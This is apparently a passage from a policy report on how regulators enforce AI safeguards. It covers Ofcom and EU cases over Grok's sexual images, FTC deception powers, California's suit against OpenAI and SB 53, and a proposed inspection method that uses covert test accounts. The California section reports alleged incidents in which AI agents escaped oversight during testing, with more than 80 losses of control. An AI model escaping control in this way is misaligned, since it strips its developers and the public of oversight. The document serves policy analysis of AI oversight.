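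The Online Safety Act treats an AI image that someone posts on X like any other post. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the making of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. Ofcom can therefore have full powers over a model in one product and largely lack them over the same model in another. After talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) nevertheless blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service, and later stopped users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography there. These changes are useful, but Ofcom may struggle to enforce them if the company changes its mind.

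The European Commission opened its own Grok case in January under the DSA. It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it filed a risk assessment beforehand, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said restricting some functions to subscribers changed nothing, because child abuse material is not a "premium privilege".

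The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, such as advertising transparency. The Grok case was still open on December 3, 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, studied the three annual risk reports X has published and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to include it in the reports. If the Commission disagrees, an AI vendor could likewise try to report on its default product and leave out the version with fewer safeguards.

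French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they proved it, this would be much stronger evidence of a commercial motive than anything public so far.

Nearly eleven months after the scandal, neither Ofcom nor the Commission has ruled on whether X broke the law over these images. X announced its filter two days after Ofcom opened its case. The prospect of a fine may have contributed to that decision, but so may the public outcry, and the timing doesn't show whether one or both did.

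### Punishing false claims in the United States

The US has no general federal law that sets a minimum for AI safeguards, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer protection law to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

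Suppose a vendor advertises that its classifier screens every request, but the classifier skips overnight batch jobs. The FTC could act even if the cause was a bug. If the vendor had promised only "industry-leading protection", the FTC would have a much harder case.

The FTC has already used this power over a classifier, though not a safety classifier. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate on general writing. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from advertising an accuracy rate without reliable evidence. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the facts, and the order carried no fine. The same rule would suit a guardrail vendor that advertised a low miss rate based on a few easy prompts.

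The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October 2026 it sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies promised with what they did. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

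A demand for documents is not an accusation of breaking the law. By November 4, the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

### California's lawsuit and its law on catastrophic risk

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, mainly because of the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI protects the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight during such experiments, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had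 escaped.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of its agents in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

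California has yet to prove the allegations in its complaint, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The case concerns internal testing, not the tiers OpenAI sells. But if California wins its claim about misleading statements, the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that misdescribes the safeguards on a cheap plan.

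California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be only $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, but it could reach billions if the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement. The state's request for court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits may matter more to OpenAI than the per-violation penalties.

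Since January 2026, a newer California law, SB 53, has forbidden developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

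SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with biological weapons or an AI carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a biology classifier runs on every tier could therefore break this law, while a false claim about a scam filter would probably be left to the FTC or California's ordinary consumer law.

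### What stricter rules could cost

Mandatory minimum safeguards can block legitimate work. A law that made Fable 5's launch filter for biology compulsory for everyone would have left the researchers it blocked without recourse. Even a ban on something with no legitimate use can hinder safety testing. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized organizations test whether AI models could produce child abuse images, because testers risked breaking the law by trying.

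Regulators could set minimum guardrails for customers nobody has vetted, let vendors relax them for customers who pass a check, and require vendors to keep records that regulators can inspect. This works less well for small firms and independent researchers, who already have trouble qualifying. A legal minimum could leave them worse off if vendors respond by vetting only large customers. Regulators could reduce this problem by approving individual researchers themselves.

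Liability for false statements can also discourage useful disclosure, because a regulator can disprove a published 2% miss rate much more easily than a promise of "robust safeguards." *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that the FTC's investigation could turn companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence against them. Outside evaluators have reason to worry too, since the investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR's published reviews are among the best sources on how these companies' safeguards perform.

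This objection is strong when disclosure is voluntary, because a cautious lawyer will advise saying less. It is much weaker if every vendor has to publish the same figures. The law can also protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A vendor that reports a 2% miss rate, with the date and the test it used, shouldn't be punished when someone invents a new jailbreak a month later, but it should be punished if it left out the tests it failed.

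Vendors could try to avoid regulation by agreeing on minimum guardrails among themselves, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, even when their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An agreement among AI vendors to refuse certain customers or stop offering a cheap unfiltered tier could face a similar challenge.

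Agreements between companies can also limit safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. A shared minimum for AI filters could likewise become a maximum if vendors agreed not to exceed it.

Sharing research on attacks, or writing an open technical standard that each vendor can choose to adopt, generally carries much less legal risk. A minimum set by a legislature mostly avoids that risk, because vendors that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

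### An inspection that could work

Suppose a law required vendors to run a cyber classifier on every request from a customer without vetted access. An inspector could start by asking a vendor for a list of all its accounts, with each one's tier, safeguard settings and monthly request count. The list should include customers with zero data retention.

The inspector then draws accounts at random from each group, such as free users, paying individuals, companies on standard terms, companies with their own contracts, and vetted customers. Drawing 60 accounts from each of these five groups gives a sample of 300. If all 60 in a group comply, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of that group's accounts are non-compliant. The inspector should also check the largest customers individually, since one may send more requests than thousands of small accounts combined.

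For each account, the inspector reads the log of setting changes, which should show who changed a safeguard, when, and on what authority. If a security firm's classifier was turned off on March 3 but the vendor didn't approve the firm until March 10, the account ran without the classifier for a week before it had permission. The inspector should also compare the settings with records of which classifiers actually ran, because the two may differ, as with the Boeing alert that was on according to the manual but off in most of the aircraft. At an hour per account, this would take one person about two months.

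Logs can be wrong or falsified, so the inspector also needs unannounced tests. It buys ordinary accounts under names the vendor won't recognize, sends requests that the classifier should block, and later asks for the logs of those accounts. Because the inspector knows what it sent, it can use every test request to check both the classifier and the log.

Covert accounts are harder to get in the vetted tiers, where the vendor checks identities. The inspector could instead ask an approved customer to send the test requests, or use a government laboratory with its own access. The inspector could also test the vetting by submitting a few applications that the vendor should reject.

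Under EU product safety law, national authorities can already buy products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use that power remotely. The power applies to finished AI systems such as chatbots. But when the Commission demands access to a model, it has to state its purpose and set a deadline, so the vendor knows a test is coming. Ofcom also uses its own tests to check the quarterly figures it receives from X, which committed in May to reviewing reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average.

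As in the Gujarat experiment, the vendor shouldn't choose or pay its inspectors. The regulator could choose and pay them, and cover the cost with a levy on all vendors. A vendor that failed an inspection would first have to fix the gap and identify the affected accounts. It would be fined for concealment or repeated failures. In the US, where federal law sets no such minimum, an inspector could compare the results only with what the vendor had promised.
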